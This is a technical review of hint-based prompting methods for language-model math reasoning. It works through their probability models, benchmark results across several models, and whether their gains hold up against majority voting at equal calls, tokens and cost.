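*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treats each sample as an independent draw that is right with probability p. With two possible answers, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as samples are added if p is above 0.5, and 0 if p is below 0.5. With p = 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over 11 samples about 25% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be more common than each of the others.

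As the number of samples grows, voting's accuracy on a whole test therefore approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. Wang, Jain and colleagues also picked out questions for which the most common answer was wrong, and accuracy on those fell with more samples.

### Hint Marginalization

A hint can change which answer is most common. Hint Marginalization, the method that Pal and colleagues propose, uses this to go beyond a vote. It keeps a probability for every answer the model has given, where Progressive-Hint Prompting follows a single line of answers:

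1. Sample several answers to the question and record how often each occurs.
2. Put each distinct answer into its own prompt as a hint, and sample the same number of new answers under each.
3. Weight the new answers by the probability of the hint that produced them, and add up the weights for each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then return the most likely answer.

In symbols, if pᵣ(h) is the probability of answer h in round r, then

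pᵣ₊₁(y) = Σₕ pᵣ(h) · p(y | hint h)

The sum runs over all the earlier answers. "Marginalization" is the statistical term for averaging over a quantity in this way, here the hint.

Pal and colleagues give an invented example with two possible answers. Without a hint, the model is right with probability 0.4. With the right answer as a hint, it is right with probability 0.8. With the wrong answer as a hint, it repeats that answer with probability 0.6 and so is right with probability 0.4. The new probability of the right answer is

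0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56

The most likely answer has changed from wrong to right. A vote over unhinted samples would have chosen the wrong answer, however many samples it used. This example applies the two-rate formula to a single question, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Another round would raise the probability of a right answer to 0.624, and the limit over further rounds is 0.667.

Feedback can also lead to a wrong answer on a question that voting would get right. Suppose the model's first answer is right with probability 0.7, and each hint round keeps a right answer with probability 0.8 but corrects a wrong one with probability only 0.1. A vote over many first answers would almost certainly be right. Three rounds of hints lower the probability of a right answer from 0.7 to 0.59, 0.51 and then 0.46, so the wrong answer becomes the most likely one.

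The weights matter more when there are several answers. In another of the paper's illustrations, the right answer is 18, but half of the first sampled answers are 17, a quarter are 16 and a quarter are 18. The model then gives three new answers under each hint. With 18 as the hint, all three are 18. With 17 as the hint, one of the three is 18, and with 16 as the hint, none is. Weighting each hint by its share of the first answers gives 18 a new probability of 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, making it the most likely answer.

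Pal and colleagues describe the general condition in terms of probability flow. The right answer becomes more likely when more probability flows into it from wrong hints than flows out of it when it is itself the hint. For a single question, this is the same inequality as before, (1 − a)·f > a·(1 − s). A revised version of the paper, *Refining Answer Distributions for Improved Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024), renames the method Refined Answer Distributions and states that the right answer's probability rises "if and only if" this condition holds.

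In practice the probabilities are rough estimates. Pal and colleagues draw 40 samples per question, usually in rounds of 5, 15 and 20. If the first five answers are all different, each hint gets only three samples in the next round. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, they use only correct hints in their solved examples, which may encourage copying and so raise s and lower f. In most of their tests, they still report higher accuracy than voting with the same number of calls.

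### What agreement between rounds shows

Progressive-Hint and Self-Hint prompting stop when two consecutive answers match. Two independent attempts seldom make mistakes that lead to the same number, so a match between them would be good evidence that the answer is correct. A match is weaker evidence here because the second attempt has the first answer in its prompt and so isn't independent.

How much a match shows depends on one further rate. Let k be the chance that the model repeats the same wrong answer. Among questions on which the two answers match, the share that are right is

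a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·k)

With a = 0.67 and s = 0.98, this share is 87% if k is 0.30. If the model repeats every wrong answer that it does not correct, k is 0.82 and the share is only 71%, little better than the 67% accuracy of the first answers. If a model always copied the hint, its answers would match on every question, so a match would give no information about whether the answer was correct.

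Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to this. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* found that models rarely changed a wrong first choice, so agreement on a letter in AQuA is probably weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement on a number in GSM8K.

The rule also prevents accuracy from reaching its long-run limit. With k at 0.82, 93% of questions stop at the second call, and 27% of all questions stop there with a wrong answer. Only the few questions whose answer changed go on to later rounds. Final accuracy is 71.7%, barely above the 71.6% after one hinted round and far below the 90% that the formula gives for unlimited rounds. However, the rule protects right answers from further revision, which limits the damage from a bad prompt.

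Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, make a similar objection to accepting a solution once the model has approved it five times in a row, because a wrong solution can pass that test and become final. They instead run many rounds without such a test, in several parallel runs, and take a vote at the end. If f is larger than 1 − s on a question, the limit is above one half and a large enough vote will be right. The vote can succeed even when the limit is below one half, because the right solutions all end in the same answer while the wrong ones often differ.

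### The assumption behind the gains

Feeding answers back can help only if the model is more likely to keep a right hint than a wrong one. With two possible answers, it keeps a right hint with probability s and a wrong hint with probability 1 − f, which are 0.8 and 0.6 in the example from Pal and colleagues. If these probabilities were equal, repeated hints would move the chance of a right answer on every question towards a limit of one half. To improve on a starting accuracy above one half, the difference between them has to be large enough to put the limit above that starting accuracy.

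Pal and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because recognizing a right answer is often easier than finding one, and they report that the responses they measured support it. But rates averaged over a whole test cannot establish it, because right hints occur mostly on easy questions.

A model that ignores hints can still appear to be influenced by them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, whatever the prompt says. Averaged over the test, 75% of its right answers stay right in the next round, and 62.5% of its wrong answers stay wrong. Right hints therefore look more influential than wrong ones, even though accuracy is 60% in every round. To find out whether the hints have any effect, an experimenter has to give the model right and wrong hints on the same questions.

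## What the methods' authors measured, by model and task

The designers of the three hint methods ran a model on a set of questions with an ordinary prompt, ran it again with their method, and compared the accuracies. These trials measure the effect of the whole procedure rather than the hint alone. They predate reasoning models and are best read as history.

### Progressive-Hint Prompting on four models

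Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding on text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Besides GSM8K, SVAMP, AQuA and MATH, they used three easier sets of school word problems: AddSub (395 questions), MultiArith (600) and SingleEq (508). They report an average over the six sets other than MATH, with each set weighted equally, so one question on AQuA (254 questions) affects the average about as much as five on GSM8K (1,319).

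The gain depended heavily on the starting prompt. With plain few-shot examples, which give answers without reasoning, the method slightly lowered the average. On text-davinci-003 it added 0.63 points to ordinary CoT and 2.15 points to Complex CoT. Zheng and colleagues conclude that hints help more when the starting prompt is better.

However, ordinary CoT did better than Complex CoT on some sets. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 scored 81.0% with ordinary CoT and 77.4% with Complex CoT. Hints raised the Complex CoT score to 80.0%, still below ordinary CoT without hints. The same thing happened on AddSub. If the baseline uses the better unhinted prompt for each set, its average is 79.15%, and Complex CoT with hints is only 0.63 points ahead. If the hinted runs also use the better prompt for each set, the gain is 1.35 points. A user could not choose prompts by their test scores, but these comparisons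 suggest that part of the 2.15-point gain made up for a poor choice of starting prompt.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Zheng and colleagues also write that more powerful models benefit more from the method. The table can be used to test this claim with Complex CoT as the starting prompt. Its last column shows the gain on GSM8K divided by the percentage of answers that were wrong at the start.

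| Model | Gain in six-set average | GSM8K without hints | GSM8K with hints | Share of GSM8K errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | +1.86 | 57.6% | 61.2% | 3.6 / 42.4 = 8% |
| text-davinci-003 | +2.15 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 4.6 / 33.0 = 14% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +1.38 | 82.8% | 85.1% | 2.3 / 17.2 = 13% |
| GPT-4 | +0.83 | 94.9% | 95.5% | 0.6 / 5.1 = 12% |

The claim holds between the two davinci models but not from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4, where the gain on GSM8K shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.6. The share of errors removed stays between 12% and 14%, so the gain is smaller mostly because GPT-4 had fewer errors to correct. This share is net of any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

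GPT-4's average gain of 0.83 points comes from very few questions. Nearly half of it comes from AQuA, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.9%, a net change of six questions. On SingleEq, accuracy stayed at 93.1%. GPT-4 averaged 2.0019 calls per question there, which is only one call in total above the minimum of two for each of the 508 questions. Its second answer therefore matched its first on 507 questions, including nearly all of the 35 or so it had got wrong.

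Some of those answers may have been wrong only according to the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. In samples from three of these sets, they found about as many faulty questions as GPT-4 had errors, or more:

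| Test | Questions checked | Badly written or with a wrong key | GPT-4's error rate without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 109 | 9 (8%) | 6.9% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 (10%) | 9.5% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 (9%) | 5.1% |

One faulty GSM8K problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. Vendrow and colleagues estimate in their introduction that 5% of GSM8K problems are faulty, while Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, a page about flawed test questions, gives the number as 88. GPT-4 missed about 67 GSM8K questions without hints and 59 with them.

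A model can still give the expected answer to a faulty question, so some of GPT-4's errors may be on sound questions. If half of its errors were on faulty questions and the hints helped only on sound ones, the method would have removed 24% of the errors on sound questions, rather than 12% of all errors. The GPT-4 row is therefore too uncertain to show that the share of errors removed has stopped rising or falling.

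MATH left much more room for improvement, and the stronger model, GPT-4, gained more on it. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.36% to 53.90% (3.54 points), while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 34.12% to 36.50% (2.38 points). GPT-4 also removed a larger share of its errors, 7% compared with 4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

GPT-4's results by topic suggest why. Its accuracy rose 6.1 points in number theory, from 49.6%, and 5.4 in geometry, from 36.5%. It rose only 2.9 points in intermediate algebra, from 23.4%, and 2.2 in prealgebra, its best topic, from 71.6%. A model that makes few errors has little to correct, and on very hard questions it corrects a smaller share of its errors. The largest gains should therefore come at starting accuracies between these extremes, and a stronger model may be closer to or further from that range, depending on the test.

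### Headline gains and same-prompt gains

The paper's abstract reports the GPT-4 results as improvements on earlier published records, such as "92% -> 95.5%" for GSM8K. Those records came from other methods and, on MATH, from another model. The paper's tables also allow the more useful comparison with GPT-4 using the same Complex CoT prompt without hints.

| Test | Earlier record | GPT-4 without hints | GPT-4 with hints | Headline gain | Same-prompt gain |
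|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 89.1% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| AQuA | 76.4% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 50.3% | 50.4% | 53.9% | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Comparing with the previous record is a legitimate way to claim a new one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hints. On GSM8K, the gain over the record is almost six times the gain from hints, because GPT-4 had already passed the record without them. On MATH the two gains are nearly equal, but only because GPT-4 without hints happened to score about the same as the earlier record-holding model.

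The abstract of "Hint-before-Solving Prompting" reports an improvement of 9.7 for Llama-2-70B-Chat, but GPT-4 wrote the hints in that trial. When the model wrote its own hints, its average rose by 2.0 points, from 65.7% to 67.7%. Fu and colleagues call the 9.7 a relative increase in one place, but it is in percentage points, from 65.7% to 75.5%.

### Which parts of the hint prompt mattered

Zheng and colleagues also ran ablations, which are trials that remove or change one part of a method. Each solution in their solved examples opens with a sentence that lists the hints ("We know the Answer Hints: ...") and another that introduces the solution ("With the Answer Hints: ..., we will answer the question"). They tried leaving out either sentence or both, and they varied whether the hints in the examples were right or wrong. The figures are averages across six datasets for text-davinci-003.

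| Version | CoT | Complex CoT |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 76.33% | 77.63% |
| Neither opening sentence | 76.80% | 78.56% |
| Only the sentence listing the hints | 76.66% | 79.08% |
| Only the sentence introducing the solution | 77.28% | 78.73% |
| Only right hints in the examples | 76.96% | 78.14% |
| Only wrong hints in the examples | 76.74% | 79.08% |
| Full version | 76.96% | 79.78% |
| Full version, one merged set of examples for all calls | 77.85% | 78.80% |

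All fourteen versions with hints beat the version without, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular wording. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both sentences are necessary, which fits the Complex CoT column but not the CoT column, where the second sentence alone did better than the two together. Even with neither sentence, hints added 0.93 points to Complex CoT.

With Complex CoT, examples with only wrong hints added 1.45 points and examples with only right hints added 0.51, as one would expect if right hints teach the model to copy. On AQuA, the right-hints version lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 46.4%. With ordinary CoT, however, the right-hints version scored slightly higher than the wrong-hints version and the same as the version with both.

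The ablations used the same test questions as the main results. The full version's score is the highest of seven hinted scores for Complex CoT, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The gains for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 are less likely to be inflated in this way, because the ablations used only text-davinci-003.

### Self-Hint prompting on two models

Chen and colleagues tested their method on text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, also with greedy decoding. The natural baseline is Plan-and-Solve prompting, which Self-Hint uses for its first round. The table also includes PS+, which needs no revisions and extends the Plan-and-Solve instruction by telling the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate carefully.

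| Model | Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot CoT | 56.4% | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | Plan-and-Solve | 58.2% | 72.0% | 42.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | PS+ | 59.3% | 75.7% | 46.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Self-Hint | 58.4% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Zero-shot CoT | 70.1% | 73.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Plan-and-Solve | 76.6% | 75.5% | 52.3% |
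| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Self-Hint | 77.1% | 76.1% | 60.6% |

With up to five rounds of revision, text-davinci-003 scored 0.2 points higher than with Plan-and-Solve on GSM8K, 0.6 higher on SVAMP and 7.5 higher on AQuA. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 0.5, 0.6 and 8.3 points. The GSM8K gains amount to about three of 1,319 questions for text-davinci-003 and seven for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the SVAMP gains to six of 1,000 for each model.

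Chen and colleagues' paper does not include the PS+ row. They copied most of their text-davinci-003 baselines, including the Plan-and-Solve figures, from the papers that introduced the methods. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* reports PS+ in the same table as those figures. PS+, which uses a longer instruction, scored higher than Self-Hint on GSM8K and SVAMP and lower on AQuA, and both averaged 60.3% over the three sets. So on this model, a better-worded single request did as well on average as Self-Hint's cycle of revisions.

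They made a similar choice with Progressive-Hint Prompting. For text-davinci-003, they list the scores of the version based on ordinary CoT, 57.5% on GSM8K and 44.4% on AQuA, and note that Self-Hint beats few-shot methods on AQuA. The version based on Complex CoT scored 71.6% and 50.0% with the same model. Self-Hint ties that version on AQuA and trails it by 13 points on GSM8K, though Self-Hint needs no solved examples.

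#### Mixed results on MATH

Chen and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of six MATH topics, ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on them three times and averaged the results. One of their baselines, RCI, asks the model to criticize its own answer and then improve it. The first two columns of figures come from Zheng and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo on MATH.

| Topic | Complex CoT, no hints | Complex CoT with Progressive-Hint | Plan-and-Solve | RCI | Self-Hint |
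|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 53.8% | 57.7% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| Algebra | 49.1% | 51.1% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Number theory | 33.4% | 35.1% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 25.7% |
| Probability | 29.7% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 23.2% |
| Precalculus | 16.8% | 16.1% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Intermediate algebra | 14.6% | 17.1% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 10.7% |

Self-Hint scored higher than Plan-and-Solve on five topics and 0.2 points lower in precalculus. Its largest gain was 7.4 points, in probability. RCI beat Self-Hint on the two hardest topics. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first plans for those topics contained too many errors for the model to repair, which is consistent with GPT-4's low correction rate in intermediate algebra.

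Self-Hint also scored 4 to 8 points below Complex CoT without hints on every topic. The gaps are consistent, although the two groups used different questions and may have used different releases of the model. For this model, good solved examples helped more than revising a plan. Repeating the runs three times does little to settle the smaller differences, because it reduces the variation between runs but not the variation from which 200 questions were drawn.

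#### Rounds and wording

Another ablation capped the number of revisions, again with text-davinci-003. For GSM8K it used only the first 200 test questions.

| Maximum number of revisions | AQuA | GSM8K, first 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Plan-and-Solve) | 42.5% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 46.8% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 63.0% |

A single revision reduced the number of correct answers on GSM8K by one. Chen and colleagues explain that the model may abandon a correct answer when it revises only once. On AQuA, the first revision added 11 of the 19 additional correct answers, and the fourth and fifth together added six. The identical results for five and seven revisions suggest that the procedure had settled by the fifth.

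They also removed "Pay attention to Comprehension and Reasoning" from the instruction. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.5% on AQuA, from 63.0% to 61.0% on the 200 GSM8K questions and from 73.5% to 72.0% on 200 SVAMP questions. Without that sentence, the revisions did not improve GSM8K accuracy over the original plan.

The main results use the round limit and wording that did best on these test questions. GSM8K gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The method beat Plan-and-Solve by four questions on the first 200 but by only about three on the whole set, so it did no better on the remaining 1,119. The comparison is imperfect because the whole-set baseline comes from another paper's run, but the first 200 include the 100 questions that guided the instruction's wording, which may explain the difference.

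### Why AQuA stands out

Self-Hint gained 19 questions on AQuA with one model and 21 with the other, but almost nothing on GSM8K and SVAMP. This may be because AQuA is a small and noisy test. Few-shot CoT on text-davinci-003 scored 48.4% in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* and 44.0% in Zheng and colleagues' trial, a difference of 11 questions between two runs of nominally the same method. Rewording the plan instruction moved the score from 42.5% to as much as 46.0%. Noise of this size could easily produce the 1.2 points that text-davinci-003 gained from Progressive-Hint Prompting, but it is a less convincing explanation for Self-Hint's two gains of about 20 questions each.

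Self-Hint removed 13% of text-davinci-003's errors on AQuA, compared with 2% on SVAMP and 0.5% on GSM8K. The models also had more errors to correct on AQuA, but this explains little of the larger gain there.

AQuA's multiple-choice format may matter more. Suppose a model drops an answer and picks one of the other four options at random. If the dropped answer was wrong, the new one has a one-in-four chance of being right, whereas a random new number on GSM8K would almost never be right. From a starting accuracy of 42.5%, such switching raises accuracy if the model is more than about three times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one. A model that can only roughly tell wrong answers from right ones could therefore improve on AQuA without getting better at solving the problems.

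A calculated result that matches none of the answer options is also a sign of a mistake. An instruction to look for errors gives the model a chance to act on that sign, but it does not always do so. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples asks for the maximum probability that neither of two stocks rises. The correct answer is (B), 0.26. The model first calculated 0.1144, which was not an option, and chose (A), 0.22. Given (A) as a hint, it calculated 0.30, also not an option, and chose (A) again. The procedure then stopped because the model had chosen the same letter twice, even though its two calculated results differed.

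*Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) found that about 30% of AQuA's test questions have near-duplicates in its public training set, so a model that saw those during training might recall a solution instead of working it out. This could raise every score on AQuA, but there is no obvious reason why it should help a revised plan more than a first one. Running Self-Hint on the same questions without the answer options would show how much of the gain comes from the multiple-choice format.

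### Hint-before-Solving Prompting on open models

Fu and colleagues tested Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, all of which have downloadable weights. Four of their six main datasets contain mathematics questions: GSM8K, AQuA, MultiArith and ASDiv (2,097 school word problems). The other two are StrategyQA, with yes/no questions that require background knowledge, and Date Understanding, with questions about calendar dates.

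They added hints to four kinds of few-shot prompt: standard prompts, which show only answers; CoT prompts; Least-to-Most prompts, which break a problem into simpler ones; and a few-shot form of Plan-and-Solve. Only the format of the solved questions changed between prompts, so this comparison is better controlled than one with copied baselines. Each cell gives the average over the six sets, first without hints and then with them.

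| Starting prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6 → 30.3 | 32.1 → 35.8 | 42.0 → 46.5 | 44.7 → 48.1 |
| CoT | 44.6 → 45.8 | 54.9 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 67.7 | 70.9 → 74.6 |
| Least-to-Most | 37.7 → 37.7 | 48.8 → 47.6 | 61.1 → 63.5 | 64.8 → 65.3 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 43.8 → 43.0 | 52.2 → 52.0 | 66.2 → 63.4 | 73.3 → 70.7 |

With CoT, the averages rose by 1.2, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.7 points. Accuracy did not fall in any of the 24 combinations of model and test, which is better evidence that the method helps than any single gain. The two-stage version's averages were within half a point of the single-call version's, so the gain does not depend on an extra call.

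Fu and colleagues' observation that larger models tended to gain more from hints depends on using CoT as the baseline. Compared with each model's best prompt without hints, CoT with hints gained 1.2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 points, which shows no such trend. For the two strongest models, the best prompt without hints was not CoT. Llama-2 70B averaged 66.2% with Plan-and-Solve, and Mixtral averaged 73.3%. On GSM8K, the choice of prompt mattered far more than the hint. Llama-2 70B scored 46.1% with CoT, 50.3% with CoT and hints, and 60.0% with Plan-and-Solve and no hints.

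Hints made Plan-and-Solve worse on average for all four models. Fu and colleagues think that a hint at the start can interfere with the planning. A plan already provides much of what a hint would, so the model has little to gain from writing both. Another possible cause is the 500-token limit on each output, because a hint leaves less room for the plan and solution. The paper does not report how often the models reached that limit.

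With standard prompts, which include no written reasoning, a hint raised Llama-2 70B's score on Date Understanding from 54.6% to 76.6%. That increase accounts for about four fifths of the model's average gain. Its GSM8K score rose only from 12.6% to 12.8%. Writing a useful idea before the answer was apparently enough to work out a date, but not to replace several steps of arithmetic.

On MATH, a harder benchmark, hints barely changed the Llama-2 models' scores. The 7B model went from 4.5% to 4.4%, the 13B from 5.6% to 5.7%, and the 70B from 11.1% to 11.4%. Mixtral rose from 27.0% to 28.6%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the Llama-2 models found the problems too difficult to write useful hints for. Zheng and colleagues' results on the hardest MATH topics showed a similar limit.

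The choice of solved examples also affected the scores. To check that their result did not depend on the examples, Fu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K and StrategyQA trials with four other sets, and CoT did better with hints than without them each time. With one of these sets, Llama-2 70B scored 53.7% on GSM8K without hints and 60.1% with them. The score without hints was 7.6 points higher than the 46.1% in the main trial, a larger gain than the 4.2 points that hints added there. GPT-4 helped to write the hints and solutions in these examples, and the questions came from the test set. This overlap could hardly have produced the gain from hints, because both prompts contained the same eight test questions, which can shift a score by at most 0.6 points on a test of 1,319.

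The paper lists Llama-2 13B with CoT at 57.7% on Date Understanding in one table and 52.4% in another, with the same settings. The average gain for that model is 1.8 points by the first table and 2.0 by the second. This discrepancy is another reason not to read much into tenths of a point.

### The gains side by side

The table collects the main same-model gains, in percentage points. A dash means that the trial did not include that test.

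| Method | Model | Baseline | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Hint | text-davinci-003 | CoT | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | – |
| Progressive-Hint | text-davinci-003 | Complex CoT | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.2 | – |
| Progressive-Hint | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Complex CoT | +2.3 | +2.1 | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Progressive-Hint | GPT-4 | Complex CoT | +0.6 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| Self-Hint | text-davinci-003 | Plan-and-Solve | +0.2 | +0.6 | +7.5 | – |
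| Self-Hint | text-davinci-003 | PS+ | −0.9 | −3.1 | +4.0 | – |
| Self-Hint | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Plan-and-Solve | +0.5 | +0.6 | +8.3 | −0.2 to +7.4, by topic |
| Hint-before-Solving | Llama-2 7B | CoT | +0.2 | – | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Hint-before-Solving | Llama-2 13B | CoT | +2.0 | – | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Hint-before-Solving | Llama-2 70B | CoT | +4.2 | – | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Hint-before-Solving | Llama-2 70B | Plan-and-Solve | −4.5 | – | −4.0 | – |
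| Hint-before-Solving | Mixtral | CoT | about +6 | – | +5.9 | +1.6 |

Most of the gains are positive, too many for chance to be a good explanation of them all. Methods that use self-generated hints raised these models' scores over the baseline prompts that the methods' designers chose. But where the table has two baselines for the same method and model, the gain varies between baselines by as much as it does between methods, and sometimes changes sign.

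The table cannot be used to rank the methods, because no model appears under all three, and the two models that appear under both Progressive-Hint and Self-Hint had different starting prompts for each method. It also cannot be used to rank models by how much hints help them, because a gain depends on how many errors the baseline left. The table does not account for the number of calls either, and a vote with as many calls as Progressive-Hint or Self-Hint prompting might have gained as much.

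Few-shot CoT can be a weak baseline for newer models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared it on GSM8K with asking the question alone. Mathstral-7B, a model that Mistral tuned for mathematics, scored at most 74.2% with solved examples from the dataset and 83.8% with the question alone. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised the score to 86.1%. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already writes out its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in mathematics, still benefited from guidance. It scored 67.3% with the question alone, up to 80.3% with examples from the dataset, and 81.4% with the one-sentence instruction.

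Answer extraction can distort a baseline even more. With one solved example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when the script searched for an answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state its final answer. A hint method that includes such a prompt would seem far better than a baseline without one.

Few-shot CoT was a reasonable baseline for text-davinci-003, but for a model like Mathstral it can make a hint method that lowers accuracy look like an improvement. For example, a hint method that scored 80% on GSM8K with Mathstral would be almost 6 points above few-shot CoT but almost 4 points below prompting with the bare question.

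## Comparisons that give every method the same compute

The methods' designers measured most of their gains by comparing two or more calls with a single call, which cannot separate the effect of a hint from the effect of trying again. An alternative use of three calls is to ask the plain question three times and take the most common answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo on the full GSM8K test set. A single call scored 76.7% and a vote over three samples scored 82.5%, a gain of 5.8 points without any hint. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, hints raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the same test by 2.3 points with an average of 2.3 calls, though from a better starting prompt that left fewer errors to correct.

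Voting needs at least three calls to improve accuracy. When two samples disagree, a vote can only pick one at random, so on average it is no more accurate than a single sample. With two calls, a hint therefore outperforms voting if it is more accurate than a single sample.

### Calls, tokens and money

Wang and colleagues measure the compute used on a question in calls, tokens and money. For n_I input tokens and n_O output tokens, the token total is n_I + n_O and the price is α₁·n_I + α₂·n_O, where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per input and output token.

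Hint loops compare less well with voting in tokens and money than in calls. A vote can request several outputs from one prompt, so its input tokens count once. A hint loop has to send a new prompt in every round, and Progressive-Hint Prompting includes all its solved examples each time. At OpenAI's August 2023 GPT-4 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, sending a 2,000-token prompt costs $0.06 and generating a 200-token solution costs $0.012.

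| | Vote over three samples | Hint loop with three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 3 |
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Output tokens | 600 | 600 |
| Total tokens | 2,600 | 6,600 |
| Price | $0.096 | $0.216 |

With the same number of calls, the loop uses 2.5 times as many tokens and costs 2.25 times as much. The cost gap narrows if the provider stores the repeated part of the prompt and charges less for it. Self-Hint prompting has no solved examples to resend, so its disadvantage by this measure is smaller.

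Wang and colleagues prefer to count tokens because a single call can contain any amount of work. To show this, they made up a strategy that packs four solutions into each call. It seemed to beat voting when they plotted accuracy against calls, but it never beat voting at the same number of tokens.

None of these measures includes waiting time. The samples in a vote can run at the same time, but each hinted round can start only after the previous one finishes.

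### The claimed 46% saving

Zheng and colleagues combined hints with self-consistency, so that each round is a vote over several sampled answers. They report in their abstract that this cut the number of samples by 46.17%. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 with Complex CoT scored 78.1% with a vote over 40 samples and no hints. With hints and ten samples per vote, it scored 78.2% and used an average of 21.5 samples per question, or 46% fewer.

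The same table includes a vote over 20 samples without hints. It scored 77.7%, only 0.4 points (about five of the 1,319 questions) below the vote over 40, with half the samples. The hints scored 0.5 points (about seven questions) higher than the 20-sample vote and used slightly more samples. Accuracy had almost levelled off by 20 samples, so nearly any reasonable method would seem to save many samples compared with a vote over 40.

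A hinted run makes a little over two calls for each sample in a vote, so the paper's table allows six comparisons between runs with nearly equal numbers of calls. The last column gives the difference in the average over the six datasets other than MATH.

| Starting prompt | Calls with hints | GSM8K with hints | Calls without hints | GSM8K without hints | Difference on GSM8K | Difference over six sets |
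|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 12.7 | 66.3% | 10 | 65.5% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| CoT | 22.1 | 67.5% | 20 | 68.0% | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| CoT | 42.3 | 68.6% | 40 | 67.3% | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Complex CoT | 12.7 | 76.9% | 10 | 76.4% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Complex CoT | 21.5 | 78.2% | 20 | 77.7% | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Complex CoT | 40.8 | 78.6% | 40 | 78.1% | +0.5 | 0.0 |

Zheng and colleagues compare runs with the same number of samples per vote, which gives the hinted run twice the compute. Compared this way, hints raised average accuracy on the six datasets by 0.9 points over these six runs. At nearly equal numbers of calls, the gain is 0.1 points. On GSM8K alone, the gain shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.5, and the hinted runs still made up to 27% more calls. Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. For example, with ordinary CoT and no hints, accuracy fell by 0.7 points when the number of samples doubled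 from 20 to 40.

On AQuA, the model scored lower with hints in all three comparisons with Complex CoT, by 2.4, 1.5 and 2.4 points. The second vote almost always gave the same answer as the first. With ordinary CoT and 40 samples per vote, the two votes matched on all 254 questions, so the 40 extra samples per question changed no answers.

### Progressive hints under a token budget

Wang and colleagues compared seven strategies on 100 random questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (university-level mathematics), CSQA (everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They ran the GPT models at a temperature of 1, which makes sampling fairly random.

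Wang and colleagues tested Progressive-Hint Prompting, Plan-and-Solve and Least-to-Most prompting on GPT-3.5, and plotted the accuracy of each against the tokens it used. A vote over ordinary chain-of-thought samples did best in most cases, though on HotpotQA a vote over Plan-and-Solve samples did better. Progressive-Hint Prompting was the least effective of the three methods. They conclude that the gains reported for all three came mainly from a larger budget.

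The result is plausible, since every copy of the solved examples in a hint loop counts towards the token budget. But it rests on plotted curves without significance tests, and with 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The evidence is stronger for the claim that hints have no large advantage at equal tokens than for the ranking of the three methods.

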